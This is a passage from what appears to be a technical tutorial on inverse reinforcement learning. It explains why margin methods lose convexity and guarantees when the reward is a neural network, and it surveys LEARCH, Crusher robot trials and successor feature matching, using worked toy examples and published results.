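Margin methods instead have trouble with inconsistent demonstrations, such as the commuter's change of route between Monday and Tuesday. In Ng and Russell's linear program, which only requires gaps of at least zero, contradictory demonstrations tend to produce the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem with an expert who chases a target that jumps to a random cell each time she reaches it. They split the demonstration wherever the target moved, restricted the inequalities to the states visited in each segment, and estimated a separate reward for each segment. This requires knowing where to split, and in their example they supplied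 the times themselves.

Slack variables are a more general answer. Suppose each of the commuter's two routes has a loss of 5 relative to the other. If she takes each route once, the total slack is at least 10 whatever the weights. Zero weights give exactly 10 and minimise the objective, so the program has a solution but learns nothing. If she takes the ring road on three days out of four, zero weights require a total slack of 20. Weights under which the ring road's reward is higher by exactly 5 require only 10, all of it for the one trip through town, which the program treats as a mistake.

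With slack, the learned reward therefore favours the choice the expert makes most of the time. But as long as the penalty on large weights is small, the ring road gets the same margin for a commuter who takes it three days out of four as for one who takes it nineteen days out of twenty, although the first commuter seems much closer to indifferent. To use this difference in frequency, a method needs a model of how often an imperfect expert makes each choice, such as the probability distribution over decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

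## What changes when the reward is a neural network

The linear methods all rely on writing a policy's return as $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, with the weights outside the expectation. With a neural reward the return is

$$J_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r_\theta(s,a),$$

and the weights $\theta$ stay inside the network. For any one setting of $\theta$ this makes no difference to planning. The network's outputs form a table of rewards, a planner can use that table like any other, and loss-augmented planning still finds the most violated constraint in one call. The sheer number of constraints is therefore no more of an obstacle than before. The trouble starts when an algorithm has to change $\theta$. Some of what it loses is a guarantee, some of it is cheap computation, and in a few cases the problem itself comes to mean something different.

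### Feature totals no longer determine the return

A cyclist can ride home over a hill or along a valley, and she takes the hill road. We describe each stretch of road by its slope $x$, which is 1 for a climb, −1 for a descent and 0 on the flat. The hill road has one climb and one descent, and the valley road has two flat stretches.

The slopes add up to zero on both roads, so the linear reward $wx$ gives them the same return whatever $w$ is. A reward of $|x|$ gives the hill a return of 2 and the valley a return of 0, which explains her choice. A learner that rode along the valley would match her total slope but earn a return of 0 under this reward.

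In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) write that matching feature totals is a sensible goal for linear rewards but is "no longer relevant" for nonlinear ones, which need a different definition of the problem. They define success as mimicking the expert's behaviour, measured by a loss, whether or not the expert is maximising any reward. Moving to nonlinear rewards therefore changes the goal, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that close feature totals mean close returns no longer applies.

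In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) prove that maximum-entropy IRL matches the expert's whole occupancy measure, not just her feature expectations, when nothing restricts or penalises the reward. To see why, consider an adversary who looks for a reward under which the learner and the expert earn different returns. If he can only use linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the largest difference he can find equals the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations, so the learner only has to match those $k$ numbers. If he can use any function of state and action, he can choose a reward that is zero everywhere except at one state-action pair, and he will find a difference wherever the learner visits that pair more or less often than the expert does. The learner then has to match the expert at every pair. A network of limited size lies between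 these two cases and moves towards full matching as it becomes more flexible. On a 128 by 128 grid with four moves in each cell, the number of equalities rises from 64, one for each of Abbeel and Ng's regions, towards 65,536.

A neural reward also requires more computation. Abbeel and Ng's loop rescores every past policy whenever the weights change, which takes one dot product per policy. With a neural reward, the algorithm has to keep each policy's occupancy measure, or a sample of its trips, and run the network over all of it again. Thirty past policies with 1,000 trips of 100 steps each would need three million network evaluations instead of thirty dot products. An algorithm could use the network's last hidden layer as a feature vector and store its averages, but they go out of date as soon as training changes the earlier layers. Maximum Margin Planning avoids most of this computation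 because it keeps no list of past policies, and each update needs only the expert's trips and the latest planned routes.

### The average of two good networks can fail

Now give the cyclist's reward two hidden units:

$$r(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x).$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, short for rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the hill road has to beat the valley road by at least 2. The valley earns nothing, since $r(0)=0$. On the hill, a unit with weight $w$ contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w)$ on the climb and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w)$ on the descent, and these add up to $|w|$. The margin constraint is therefore

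$$|w_1| + |w_2| \ge 2.$$

The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both satisfy the constraint, and both give the reward $|x|$, since one is the other with the two units swapped. But their average, (0, 0), makes the reward zero everywhere and fails the constraint. A constraint on a linear reward allows all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Here the constraint removes a diamond from the middle of the plane, so a straight line between two acceptable points can pass through the diamond.

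Larger networks have many more such duplicates. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged (*Model Merging*, 2026). A layer of 64 units has 64 factorial orderings, about $10^{89}$, and the counts for different layers multiply. Researchers measure the effect with the loss barrier, which *REPAIR* (2022) defines as the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two sets of weights exceeds the linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. A convex loss never has a positive barrier. According to *REPAIR*, the barrier between independently trained networks is typically large.

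Reordering may not be the only cause of non-convexity. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports experiments that reordered the units of one trained network to match another's as closely as possible. The barrier fell sharply, and in wide enough networks it disappeared. In narrower networks the experimenters found no reordering that removed it, which suggests that those networks had learned different solutions. The networks were not reward models, but the cyclist's reward is a small example of the same problem. The weights (1, 1) give a reward of 2 for climbing and nothing for descending, and (−1, −1) give the reverse. Both explain her trip, but no reordering turns one into the other, and their average is again (0, 0).

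A margin method that minimises the squared length of the weights would have four equally good solutions here, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, which give three different rewards. For a linear reward, the same criterion has a single minimiser.

Averaging the rewards instead of the weights would work, because the margin constraints are linear in the reward values, so the average of two rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them. The average of "2 for climbing" and "2 for descending" is $|x|$. But a network of a given size may be unable to compute the average of two functions that it can compute separately. Computing the average in general takes both networks side by side. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the functions a fixed architecture can compute do not form a convex set, except possibly when its activation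 function is a polynomial. With ReLU or sigmoid units, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within some fixed distance of it, however large the distance.

The same paper identifies two further problems. First, a network may be able to approach a function ever more closely without reaching it, in which case its weights grow without limit. For example, a reward might jump from 0 to 1 at a city boundary. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(kx)-\mathrm{ReLU}(kx-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/k$, so a sharper jump needs a larger $k$, and no finite $k$ gives a perfect one. Second, two nearly identical functions may need weights that are far apart. Gradient descent can then have a very small error while still far from the best weights, and because small errors produce small steps, it may take a long time to reach them. These results rule out the usual convexity-based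 proofs that a margin method will succeed, but they do not prove that it will fail, because it does not have to reproduce one particular reward.

The problem can stay convex when the reward is a nonlinear function of its inputs, as long as the reward is linear in its parameters. In *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of methods that infer an objective from decisions, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) point out that a reward built from fixed basis functions meets this condition. So does one built from kernels, which measure how similar an input is to each recorded decision, and kernels typically make the problem no harder to solve. Freezing every layer of a network except the last would also make the problem convex again, with the last hidden layer as the features. Convexity is lost when training adjusts the features too, and learning the features is the main reason for using a network.

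### A gradient without a guarantee

With a neural reward, the hinge form of Maximum Margin Planning becomes

$$c(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_\rho\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\big(r_\theta(s,a)+l_i(s,a)\big) - \sum_{s,a}\rho_i(s,a)\,r_\theta(s,a)\Big] + \frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The cyclist's reward is convex in its weights, so the maximum over policies is convex too. But the expert's return has a minus sign in front of it, which makes that term concave. For both terms to be convex for every possible expert, the reward would have to be both convex and concave in its weights, and only a linear function plus a constant is both.

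An algorithm can still compute a gradient. If an exact planner finds a single best policy $\rho_i^*$ for each map, a tiny change in the weights will not alter which policy is best, so

$$\nabla c(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_i^*(s,a)-\rho_i(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) + \lambda\theta.$$

This is the linear update with the feature vector replaced by the gradient $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, which backpropagation computes.

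When the reward is a neural network, there is no longer any guarantee about where the updates lead, because the objective is generally not convex in the network's weights. The fast convergence in *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) relies on convexity, since a convex function's value and slope at one point give a lower bound on it everywhere else.

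A network with one hidden unit is enough to break this. Let $r(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ and record four of the cyclist's trips. On three of them she takes the hill road over the valley road, and on the fourth she takes a road that climbs over one that descends. Each choice has to win by 2. The three hill trips require $|w|\ge2$ and the fourth requires $w\ge2$, so $w=2$ satisfies everything. Without the weight penalty, the objective is

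$$c(w) = \tfrac34\max(0,\,2-|w|) + \tfrac14\max(0,\,2-w).$$

Suppose training starts at $w=-0.5$, where $c=1.75$ and the slope is 0.5. Gradient descent lowers $w$ until it reaches −2, where $c=1$, and stays there, since the objective rises in both directions. The learned reward favours descents and gets the fourth trip wrong. If $c$ were convex, the slope at −0.5 would guarantee a value of at least 3 at $w=2$, but the value there is 0.

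More hidden units make this failure less likely. If the reward is a sum of $m$ such units, gradient descent with small steps gets stuck in this way only when every unit starts with a negative weight. With ten units and random signs, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. Some convergence proofs for neural rewards also depend on very wide networks, although they use a different argument.

Cutting-plane methods, which add the most violated constraint to a short list in each round, lose their guarantees too. An exact planner can still find that constraint, but optimising over the list is now a non-convex problem, so a solver may return a poor solution or miss weights that satisfy every constraint. The compact program based on the planner's dual has the same weakness, because $r_\theta$ enters its inequalities nonlinearly.

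One guarantee still holds when the reward is a neural network. Let $\hat\rho$ be the best policy for the learned reward on map $i$. It earns at least as much of that reward as the expert's policy, so the bracket in $c(\theta)$ is at least as large as the loss of $\hat\rho$. Ratliff and colleagues stress this bound for linear rewards in *Learning to Search*, but the argument doesn't depend on linearity. A user can therefore check the brackets after training. If they are all zero, the planner's routes have zero loss on the training maps, whatever training procedure produced the weights. For the cyclist stuck at $w=-2$, the objective is 1, above the average loss of 0.5.

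The problem would remain non-convex even without the margin constraints. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a version of IRL that has no margins and looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. They report that earlier optimality results for linear rewards do not apply to neural ones, and they name the network's non-convexity, combined with the inner problem, as an obstacle to proving new results. The CS 285 complaint about "constrained optimization" is therefore wrong to blame the constraints for the lack of convexity.

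### Limits on the weights control less

A margin method has to limit the weights somehow, since doubling the weights of a linear reward doubles the expert's lead over every other policy. In a ReLU network without biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its inputs, each layer multiplies the effect. If the network has $L$ layers,

$$r_{c\theta}(s,a) = c^L\, r_\theta(s,a) \quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

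Doubling every weight multiplies the reward by 8 in a network with three layers and by 1,024 in one with ten. With ten layers, increasing every weight by 26% makes the reward ten times as large.

A penalty on squared weights is correspondingly weak. Doubling the expert's lead quadruples the penalty for a linear reward, but raises it by only 15% for a ten-layer network. The same reward can also have different penalties, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the reward unchanged but generally changes the penalty. The linear program minimises the weights needed to achieve the margins, and with a given set of features this also keeps the reward small. The neural version still favours small weights, but their size is much less informative about the reward. A designer can instead limit the reward values directly, as Ng and Russell did with their cap, or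 limit how quickly the reward changes between similar inputs, as the Lipschitz penalties of adversarial methods do.

There is some evidence that ordinary training produces large margins without any limit. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study classifiers whose output $\Phi(\theta;x)$ scales with the weights in the same way as the reward above. Each training input $x_n$ has a label $y_n$ of 1 or −1, and the network is right when $y_n\Phi(\theta;x_n)$ is positive. To compare weights of different sizes, they define a normalised margin:

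$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n\, y_n\,\Phi(\theta;x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

They consider training with a standard classification loss and no constraints. Once the loss is low enough to imply that every training example is correct, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases again, and the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero. They also show where the direction of the weights ends up. Every limit point lies along a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

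$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\Phi(\theta;x_n)\ge1 \ \text{ for every } n.$$

The margin problem here is the support vector machine's problem with a neural network in place of the linear score. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a convex problem this guarantees a global optimum, but here it does not. Still, gradient descent is in effect working on a margin problem that is not explicit in the training objective.

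The normalised margin grows slowly during training. When Lyu and Li trained networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. For ReLU networks, their proof assumes infinitely small steps.

Part of this result could apply to IRL. The expert's lead over a competing policy, $J_\theta(\pi_E)-J_\theta(\pi)$, is a sum of network outputs with fixed coefficients, so it scales with the weights in the same way as a classifier's output. The theorem would therefore cover reward learning if the list of competitors were fixed, the loss summed $e^{-\text{lead}}$ over that list, and the expert could strictly beat every competitor. Practical IRL does not meet these conditions. A complete list would be far too long, so a planner supplies new competitors as the weights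 change. An inconsistent expert cannot strictly beat every competitor. Once every margin holds, the gradient of the hinge loss is zero apart from the weight penalty, so nothing increases the normalised margin further. Adversarial methods do train a classifier, but the learner's half of the training data changes with every policy update.

### A reward can memorise the demonstrations

Suppose a network gives a reward of 1 to every stretch of road on the commuter's recorded trip and 0 to every other stretch. Assume that all routes have the same number of stretches and never repeat one. If the loss counts the stretches of a route that are not on hers, each route's return is lower than hers by exactly its loss. All the constraints of Maximum Margin Planning therefore hold with no slack. They would also hold if she had chosen her turns at random, and the same network would give zero reward everywhere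 in another city.

A reward based on minutes and stops could not do this, but a large network that takes locations or camera images as input can come close. With such a network, satisfying the constraints is much weaker evidence that the reward has captured the task.

Ho and Ermon describe the same danger for occupancy matching. IRL over all possible rewards easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations. In a large environment, most of the expert's estimated occupancy is exactly zero, and a learner that matched it would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the data. For example, fifty trips of 20 steps cover at most 1,000 pairs, so in a city with 100,000 pairs the learner would have to avoid at least 99% of them. Ho and Ermon soften the matching by adding a penalty on the reward.

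Abbeel and Ng's pessimistic bound on the number of demonstrations is about 100,000 for 64 features. It would rise to about 190 million with one feature for each of the 65,536 state-action pairs on their grid.

Overfitting is a separate problem from non-convexity. Chan and colleagues warn that kernel methods can represent arbitrarily complex functions and may overfit even though the optimisation stays convex, and they pass on the advice to penalise complexity. A perfect optimiser for neural networks would therefore not prevent overfitting, and might even find the memorised solution sooner.

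Too little flexibility also does harm, as with the cyclist's linear reward on slope. A designer can check for too much flexibility by testing whether the learned reward predicts the expert's routes on maps that the algorithm did not see in training. The margins on the training maps cannot show whether the reward is too flexible.

### Approximate planners miss constraints

The gradient formula assumes that the planner finds the best policy. A neural reward does not by itself make planning harder, but people tend to use one when states are images or continuous measurements. Exact planning is usually impossible in those settings, so they have to use a short search or a partly trained policy instead.

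Under the commuter's starting weights, the town route violated its margin by 2. A planner that misses this route will return the early exit, which ties with the ring road once the losses are subtracted. The measured violation is then zero, and learning stops with a constraint still violated. A planner can also return a worse route than the expert's, which makes the measured violation negative. An exact planner never does that, because the expert's policy is one of its options.

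The best evidence on such errors comes from structured prediction, where a program predicts many linked outputs at once, such as all the topics of a news article. Its margin methods have the same form as Maximum Margin Planning, but they search for the highest-scoring set of outputs instead of planning a route. In *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, Finley and Joachims (2008) start from the guarantees of a cutting-plane method with exact search. The method finishes in a polynomial number of steps and solves the problem to any desired precision, and its slack variables bound the training loss.

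They then compare two kinds of approximate search. An undergenerating search, such as greedy search, covers only some of the possible outputs. Training still finishes, but it may miss violated constraints. If the search always reaches a known fraction of the best score, they can bound how far the result is from the optimum. An overgenerating search covers a larger set that includes impossible outputs, such as a label that is half on and half off. Training then satisfies all the real constraints to within the chosen precision, but it also satisfies some unnecessary ones, so the result may be worse than it needs to be. In IRL, using a policy from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is like undergenerating, since the policy can never earn more than the best one. Using the planner's dual is like overgenerating, because it gives an upper bound on the best score.

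In their experiments on six labelling tasks, the worst results came from training with loopy belief propagation, a fast undergenerating method that passes messages between neighbouring variables. On Reuters news articles, the model trained this way got 15.8% of labels wrong, the same as giving every article one fixed set of labels. The model trained with exact search got 5.6% wrong. Finley and Joachims attribute the poor results to bad local maxima, which caused the search to miss violated constraints and training to stop too early, as with the commuter's missing town route. Training with overgenerating search worked about as well overall as training with exact search, as long as the same kind of search also made the final predictions. On the Yeast task, a model trained with exact search had a 20% error rate when exact search also made the predictions and 46% when an overgenerating search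 made them.

They also deliberately weakened an exact search so that, during training, it returned outputs with only a given fraction of the best score. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels on test data when exact search was used for prediction.

| Share of best score | Scene | Yeast | Reuters | Mediamill | Synth1 | Synth2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1 | 20.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
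| 90% | 10.7 | 20.1 | 5.5 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 11.1 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 30.0 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 30.4 | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 0% | 71.0 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| One fixed answer | 18.1 | 25.1 | 15.8 | 25.4 | 16.3 | 10.0 |

At 90% planner quality, performance barely drops on four of the six tasks, though errors nearly double on Synth1. At 70%, three of the six models do worse than a fixed answer. Performance doesn't decline steadily as planner quality falls, so a planner's average quality is a poor guide to how its mistakes will affect the learner.

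Kulesza and Pereira explain why with two small examples in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*. In one, three items each need a label, and each pair of items has one label in common. Only one pair can match at a time, and the program has to learn which. If the three possible matches score 4, 3 and 3, the right answer scores 4. A relaxed search can give every item half of each of its labels and get half of every score, for a total of 5. Its score is guaranteed never to exceed 1.5 times the true best. Yet no weights let it answer all three versions of the problem correctly, although exact search does so with all weights equal to 1.

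In the other example, the approximate search is loopy belief propagation. It gives the correct output for both training examples at the weights (1, −1), but a perceptron never learns those weights. The perceptron corrects its weights after each mistake as if the search were exact. Each pass through the two training examples changes the weights by (−0.05, +0.05), so they keep moving away from (1, −1) indefinitely. The same could happen in IRL if a planner's response to changes in the reward were systematically distorted.

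Other results are more encouraging. Kulesza and Pereira prove that a perceptron with relaxed search makes a limited number of mistakes whenever some weights separate the data by a margin under that search. Ratliff and colleagues report in *Learning to Search* that subgradient training performed well on large laser-scan classification tasks that needed approximate search. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2017), in *A Learning Error Analysis for Structured Prediction with Approximate Inference*, conclude from theory and from tests on text that approximate search can lead to learning errors as low as those of exact search. Approximate planning is therefore often good enough, but a user has to test it together with the learning algorithm. The theorems of Finley and Joachims and of Kulesza and Pereira assume scores that are linear in the weights. With a neural reward, the problem is also non-convex, so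 when a run fails it may be unclear whether the non-convexity or the planner's errors caused the failure.

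## Extending margin and linear methods to nonlinear rewards

Maximum Margin Planning is no longer convex when its reward is a neural network, because the algorithm has to search over the network's weights. But the margin objective is still convex in the rewards, the numbers the network assigns to each stretch of road. In the 2000s, roboticists used this fact to learn nonlinear rewards while keeping the margin objective. Other researchers kept the reward linear and learned its features. A group working on self-driving cars trained a deep network directly on a margin loss and replaced the planner with a random sample of trajectories.

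### Descent on the cost function itself

Route planners usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of a stretch of road with features $x$, where $c$ can be any function, not only a weighted sum. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues write the margin objective as

$$R[c] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_{s,a}\rho_i(s,a)\,c(x_{sa}) \;-\; \min_\rho\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\big(c(x_{sa})-l_i(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

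This is the hinge form with costs instead of rewards and no weight penalty. It is convex in $c$, just as the linear version is convex in $w$, because every route's cost is linear in the values of $c$.

The slope of the objective with respect to $c(x)$, the cost of a feature vector $x$, is the number of times the expert's route passes through places with those features minus the number of times the planner's route does, averaged over the maps. To reduce the objective, the algorithm should therefore raise the cost of whatever the planner's routes pass through and lower the cost of whatever the expert's pass through. Together, these slopes form the functional gradient, which has one entry for each possible input to the cost function, whereas an ordinary gradient has one for each weight. The functional gradient contains corrections only for feature vectors that occur on the recorded and planned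 routes, so a learning algorithm has to generalise these corrections to other places.

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended Maximum Margin Planning to nonlinear rewards with boosting, which builds a complicated predictor by adding up many simple ones. Its algorithm, MMPBoost, trains a simple classifier or regressor to separate the features on the planner's routes from those on the expert's. It then adds the output as a new feature and runs linear Maximum Margin Planning again with the enlarged feature set. The linear step keeps the costs positive, which planners such as A* require. Ratliff and colleagues later wrote that MMPBoost was harder to implement and tended to converge more slowly than its successor, LEARCH ("learning to search").

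LEARCH keeps costs positive by learning their logarithm $s(x)$ and using $c(x)=e^{s(x)}$. It starts with $s=0$, so that every stretch of road costs 1, and repeats four steps:

1. On each map, compute the cost of every stretch, subtract the loss, and plan the cheapest route.
2. Label every feature vector on the planned route +1 and every one on the expert's route −1.
3. Train a classifier or regressor $h_t$ to predict the labels from the features.
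4. Add a small multiple of it to the log-cost, $s_{t+1}=s_t+\alpha_t h_t$.

The cyclist from the previous section prefers a hill road, with one climb ($x=1$) and one descent ($x=-1$), to a valley road with two flat stretches ($x=0$). At the start both roads cost 2. The valley road has a loss of 2, one for each stretch she did not ride, so the loss-augmented planner picks it at a cost of 0. Flat stretches get the label +1, and the climb and the descent get −1. A small regression tree can fit these labels exactly. With a step size of 0.5, the cost of a flat stretch rises to $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and the cost of a climb or descent falls to about 0.61. The hill road now costs 1.21 and the valley road 3.30. The valley road still costs 1.30 after the planner subtracts the loss, so one step has satisfied the margin.

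A linear regressor would have learned nothing here. The best linear fit to the labels is zero everywhere, because the climb and the descent have the same label and their slopes cancel. Training would stop with the margin still violated by 2, even though the objective is convex and a better cost function exists. Convexity in $c$ rules out bad local minima only for an algorithm that can move in every direction, but LEARCH can move only in the directions its regressor can represent.

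The theory has the same gap, because Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the exact functional gradient always lowers the objective, but have no such proof for the fitted function $h_t$. With the exact gradient, if the slope at some $x$ is $g$, an exponentiated step changes the cost by $c\,(e^{-\alpha g}-1)$, which always has the opposite sign to $g$. They leave it to future work to establish when the approximation $h_t$ performs well.

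When the regressor is a neural network, the problem is non-convex again, but less severely, because each round is ordinary supervised learning with fixed labels. If a network fits the labels badly, the planner's next routes will be wrong in the same places and produce new labels there. Two solutions can also now be averaged, since a sum of networks can always include the networks from both. However, the model grows with every round. A hundred rounds with 15 hidden units each add up to 1,500 units, and a robot has to evaluate all of them for every cell of its map. The number of rounds also replaces the penalty on large weights, so the designer limits the model's complexity by stopping early.

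### LEARCH on robots

In one test, Ratliff and colleagues trained planners on routes that an expert had drawn on an overhead image. The only features were blurred copies of the greyscale image. On an unseen part of the image, the planner with the best linear cost function took the shortest path. After six rounds, LEARCH with linear regressors reproduced the expert's behaviour well.

This version of LEARCH has a cost of $e^{w\cdot x}$, with as many weights as the linear model, so its success comes from the exponential. A planner takes a detour only if it lowers the total cost, and if the lowest terrain cost is 80% of the highest, no detour more than 25% longer than the direct route can do that. Exponentiated costs easily reach the large ratios that long detours require, since ten steps that each raise one log-cost by 0.5 and lower another by 0.5 make the first terrain's cost about 22,000 times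 the second's. The fitting step also rescales the features, so a feature does not dominate merely because its values are large. But the exponential would not solve the cyclist example. Since $e^{w}+e^{-w}$ is at least 2, the hill would cost at least as much as the valley for any $w$.

By 2009, Ratliff and colleagues had also trained small neural networks, used as regressors, on a margin objective for problems where the program could check every option. One program chose the next foothold for a four-legged robot from 961 candidates, using networks with 15 hidden units. Another chose how a robot hand should grasp an object from 2,496 possibilities, using networks with three hidden units. The grasp predictor learned from 22 examples at a time and typically produced sensible grasps for the object left out.

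The largest test used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle that planned its routes with cost maps made from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had previously tuned these maps by hand, which usually took several days per site. A team member who had not worked on the maps drew test routes across an area of about 60 square kilometres. The average loss on these routes was 0.551 with the LEARCH map and 0.675 with the engineers' map. LEARCH became the default way of making the maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres with them in official trials.

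At two sites, Crusher also drove the same course with different maps. Its on-board sensors scored the risk of the ground it crossed.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, LEARCH | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Site 1, engineers | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Site 2, LEARCH | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Site 2, engineers | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
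| Site 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the LEARCH maps, the vehicle drove slightly further but faster, and the total risk was 23% lower at one site and 15% lower at the other. At the second site, the vehicle crossed worse ground with the engineers' map than with no map. The test covered only two courses, and the risk score comes from a perception system that engineers had also tuned by hand.

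These results provide limited evidence about neural networks. The team tried linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and a mostly linear cost with a few regression trees added as features. The mostly linear cost worked best overall. The more flexible regressors often fitted the training routes better but the test routes worse because they overfitted, as flexible rewards are likely to do.

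The team also gave up some convexity to cope with human error. People often steer further around obstacles than any cost function can justify. If all the ground on the expert's route and a shorter one looks the same, the shorter route is always cheaper, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost of that ground towards zero and spoils what it has learned from other examples. Dividing the visit counts of each route by their overall size removes this bias. The team also replaced the expert's route with the cheapest route inside a corridor around it, so that small errors in the drawn route do not matter. The objective then contains a second minimisation and is no longer convex. Ratliff and colleagues report that every local minimum they reached was satisfactory as long as they trained on more than a few examples, and that corridors lowered the test loss unless they were too wide.

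### Linear rewards with learned features

Another way to keep the old formulation is to leave the reward linear and have an algorithm construct the features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a large collection of simple components, which a designer must still supply, and build features by joining them with "and". Such an algorithm could discover the commuter's dislike of stopping in the rain without a designer listing that combination. It keeps only the combinations relevant to the expert's behaviour. It returns both the features and the reward, which can be used in any new environment where the components are defined.

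The same three researchers moved further from a list of features in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their method picks a set of reference points, for instance the feature values of the states the expert visited, and learns a reward $u$ at each one. A kernel then measures how similar every other state is to the reference points and fills in the remaining rewards:

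$$r = K_{r,u}^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}\,u.$$

The matrix $K_{r,u}$ holds the similarities between the states and the reference points, and $K_{u,u}$ holds those among the reference points. For a fixed kernel, the reward is linear, with $u$ as its weights. The method also learns the kernel's parameters, which determine how much each original feature counts towards similarity, and the reward is not linear in those. It chooses $u$ and the kernel together by maximising the probability of the demonstrations plus a term that favours simple rewards. The method keeps a nearly linear reward but drops the margins, so it can learn from experts who act inconsistently.

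Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use a neural network to learn the features and return to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The successor features of a state-action pair are the discounted feature totals that a policy can expect from that point on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\phi(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

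Their average over starting states is the policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$. A network learns $\psi^\pi$ from experience, because the totals from now on must equal the current features plus $\gamma$ times the totals from the next step on. The reward weights then need no optimisation at all. Among all weights of a given length, those that expose the largest difference between the expert and the learner point in the direction

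$$w \;\propto\; \mu_E-\mu(\pi).$$

Abbeel and Ng's projection method uses the same kind of direction but solves a complete planning problem every time $w$ changes. Jain and colleagues improve the policy by one gradient step and then recompute $w$. This takes little computation because the expected return from any state-action pair is linear in $w$. It equals $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$, so the same network gives the value of an action under the new weights without retraining.

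Another network learns the features $\phi$ at the same time. In the best version, it learns to predict the next state from the current features and the action. This task does not depend on the expert, so the method avoids training a reward network against a policy, which is what makes adversarial methods unstable. The features describe only states, so the demonstrations do not have to include the expert's actions.

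The researchers tested the method on ten control tasks with a simulated cheetah, four-legged robot and two-legged walker. Each learner saw one demonstration and practised for a million steps. The table shows the published returns averaged over the ten tasks, and the highest possible return is 1,000. The adversarial methods train a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish expert behaviour from learner behaviour. TD7 and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms that improve the policy, and TD3 is the weaker of the two.

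| Method | With TD7 | With TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor feature matching | 810 | 793 |
| Adversarial, compares state transitions | 676 | 562 |
| Adversarial, compares single states | 624 | 420 |

Copying the expert's actions scored only 139. Successor feature matching had the best score on six of the ten tasks. On the running cheetah it scored 649, while the adversarial methods in the table reached about 780. Its clearest advantage is that its performance drops very little with a weaker learning algorithm.

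The choice of features affected the scores more than the choice between matching and an adversary. Averaged in the same way, the scores were 810 with features that predict the next state, 731 with adversarially trained features, 707 with features that compress the state, and 553 with a fixed random network. With random features the method is truly linear, and it did worse than both adversarial methods.

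Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over to Jain and colleagues' method only if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this in general, and rely on their experiments to suggest that it is roughly true. Like the projection method, their method gives the user a policy but no reward function to reuse elsewhere.

### The current case for linear and convex methods

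Some researchers still prefer a convex problem, even if it requires a simpler reward. Zhu and colleagues focus on psychology and neuroscience, where researchers use IRL to estimate what an animal is pursuing and then base later analyses and experiments on the estimate. Those later results would be hard to reproduce if a second run of the same program could reach a different local minimum. The convex problem is also fast to solve. In their example of an expert chasing a target that moves 48 times on a 48 by 48 grid, estimating the rewards for all the segments took 0.43 seconds, and the rewards predicted 94% of 2,022 moves.

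Like Ng and Russell's original program, this method requires a known transition matrix and a separate reward for every state. With a million states, the program would have to invert a matrix with a trillion entries.

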